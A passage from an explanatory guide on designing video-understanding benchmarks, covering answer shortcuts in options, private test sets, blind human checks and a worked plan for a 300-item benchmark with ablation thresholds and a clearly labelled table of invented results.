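Visual options can have shortcuts too. In future prediction, the correct option is the only one whose frames are always in their natural order. A model might pick it without using the opening frames, just by knowing that blocks fall and don't jump back up. An evaluator can check for this by showing the options without the opening frames.

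### Questions from templates and language models

Templates let designers control the exact content of each question and produce thousands of questions with little effort. They also create regular patterns in the answers. In VSI-Bench's counting questions, for example, "2" is usually right. Designers can reduce these patterns by balancing the answers within each template, then check for any that remain with a text-only model trained on the questions.

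Language models produce more varied questions but can give away the answer in the wording. A common method is to write the correct option and change one detail at a time to get the wrong ones:

- She opens the red door slowly.
- She opens the blue door slowly.
- She closes the red door slowly.
- She opens the red door quickly.

"Opens", "red" and "slowly" each appear in three of the four options, and only the first option has all three. A model can find the correct answer by picking the option that most resembles the others. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the designers of TemporalBench, another video test, found that language models often did this with the test's options. Designers can avoid the pattern by combining the details evenly. For example, pairing "opens" or "closes" with "red" or "blue" gives four options in which each detail appears twice, so no option resembles the others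 most.

TimeBlind uses a language model more safely. GPT-5 wrote the questions and described the two videos needed for each set. People then found or made the videos, and two reviewers had to approve every combination of video and question. Any hint in GPT-5's wording is the same for both videos, so it can't help a model get both right.

### Keeping the questions private

A designer can also keep the questions and answers private and run the models on request. This prevents developers from training on the test, either deliberately or by accidentally collecting the questions from the web.

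Keeping a test private doesn't prevent a model from knowing the works the questions are about, or from learning patterns in similar public questions. The text-only model that beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions, for example, did so on a private test.

Keeping a test private also makes it harder to check, because outside researchers can't look for wrong answers or test whether models can answer the questions without the images. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that built it, so the test stays private only if the company doesn't keep or train on them. A reasonable compromise is to release a random sample of the questions, publish the blind scores for the private ones, and let an independent group audit the full set. EvaOmni instead released everything, including the evidence intervals, which makes it easy to audit but also easy to train on.

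### People with and without the input

None of these methods guarantees a good question, so designers should also test each question on people. Those who have the input should usually answer correctly, and those who don't should do no better than chance.

| People with the input | People without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The question needs the input |
| Right | Right | The text gives away the answer |
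| Wrong | Wrong | The question is too hard or unclear, or the answer key is wrong |
| Wrong | Right | The answer key follows common sense but not the video |

Many designers run only the first half of this test. TimeBlind, MVP, MF2 and SF20K-Test all report high scores for people who had the videos, but those scores don't show whether people needed the videos. EvaOmni's reviewers judged whether each question could be answered from the text. But a reviewer who has just watched the video knows the answer, and may not notice how easy it would be to guess. Asking people who haven't watched the video to answer the questions is a better check.

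Human scores can also be inflated if the same person sees related items and answers by comparing them. TimeBlind assigned the four combinations of video and question in each set to four different people, so nobody could work out an answer by comparing the two videos. MF2 showed participants one claim at a time, but they might have remembered its partner, which Zaranis and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

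Designers also need to run the blind test on models, because models can learn patterns that people miss, as they did on the original VQA questions.

### A plan for a 300-item benchmark

Suppose a team wants to build a video benchmark with 300 items. The first step is to state what a high score should mean, for example:

*The model can follow where a person puts an object, and in what order, in a silent 20-second clip.*

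The team films each scene twice. In one clip, a woman puts her keys in a bowl, takes them out and puts them in a drawer. In the other, she uses the drawer first and then the bowl. Both clips come with the question "Where does she put the keys first?" and the options bowl, drawer, shelf and coat pocket. The shelf and the coat are visible in both clips. The clips are silent because the clink of keys in a bowl could reveal the order.

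The final benchmark needs 150 such pairs. If 18% of the filmed pairs fail review, as on EvaOmni, the team has to film about 183. Across the benchmark, each place should be the correct answer in a quarter of the questions that list it, so that a model gains nothing by favoring "drawer".

**Ablations.** The claim is about sight and order, so the team chooses tests that remove one or both:

1. The question and options without the clip, which tests whether the text gives away the answer.
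2. The same text for a model trained on other questions from the benchmark, which tests for hidden patterns. Both clips of a pair must be in the same fold. Otherwise the model could learn "bowl" from one clip and wrongly repeat it for the other, which would hide real patterns.
3. One random frame.
4. All the frames in random order.
5. Captions of the frames in the correct order. A good description should be able to convey where the keys went, so a high score here wouldn't contradict the claim. The team reports the score but sets no limit.

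The highest acceptable score on each test depends on what a model could achieve without a shortcut. With only the text, it has to guess among four options, so it should score about 25%. With shuffled frames, it can rule out the shelf and the pocket but can't tell whether the bowl or the drawer came first, so 50% is acceptable. The 50% limit also applies to a single frame, which may show the keys in one of those two places.

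The team adds a margin for sampling error. For an expected accuracy p on 300 items, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 300)

This gives 4.9 points at 25% and 5.7 points at 50%. The limits are therefore about 30% for the two text-only tests and 56% for the single frame and the shuffled frames.

A model can exceed a limit by luck about 2.5% of the time. If five models guess independently, the chance that at least one exceeds its limit is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. If only one model exceeds its limit, the team should rerun it with the options in a different order before changing any questions.

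**Human checks.** Three people watch each clip and answer the question, and three others answer from the text alone. Nobody gets both clips of a pair. This takes 300 × 6 = 1,800 answers. A pair stays in the benchmark if at least two of the three viewers are right about each clip. If viewers are right 95% of the time, a good clip passes more than 99% of the time. The team also reviews any question that all three people without the clip got right. Random guessing would cause this on about five of the 300 items, so the team shouldn't delete such questions automatically.

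Keeping only pairs that viewers answered correctly raises those viewers' average score. The published human score should therefore come from new people.

**Scores to publish.** With invented results, the table might look like this:

| Test | Single items | Both clips right | Pass mark for single items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with the clip | 95% | 91% | at least 90% |
| People, text only | 26% | not applicable | at most 30% |
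| Model, full clip | 71% | 50% | none |
| Model, text only | 27% | 1% | at most 30% |
| Trained text-only model | 28% | 0% | at most 30% |
| Model, one random frame | 46% | 21% | at most 56% |
| Model, shuffled frames | 52% | 24% | at most 56% |
| Model, captions in order | 58% | 33% | none |

The input gap is 71 − 27 = 44 points, but shuffling the frames removes only 19 of them. The other 25 come from recognizing which two places the woman used. To measure how well the model follows order, an evaluator should therefore compare its 71% with the 52% for shuffled frames rather than the 27% for text only.

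The "both clips right" scores are less precise because there are only 150 pairs. A score of 50% has a margin of error of eight points. The team should also publish the number of refusals, the prompts, the number of frames and the individual answers, so that others can recalculate the scores.

If the model had scored 65% with shuffled frames, the team would have to look for visible clues to the order of events. For example, if the woman left the drawer open after using it, a frame of her putting the keys in the bowl with the open drawer behind her would show that she had used the drawer first. The team could refilm those scenes with the drawer closed and repeat the test.
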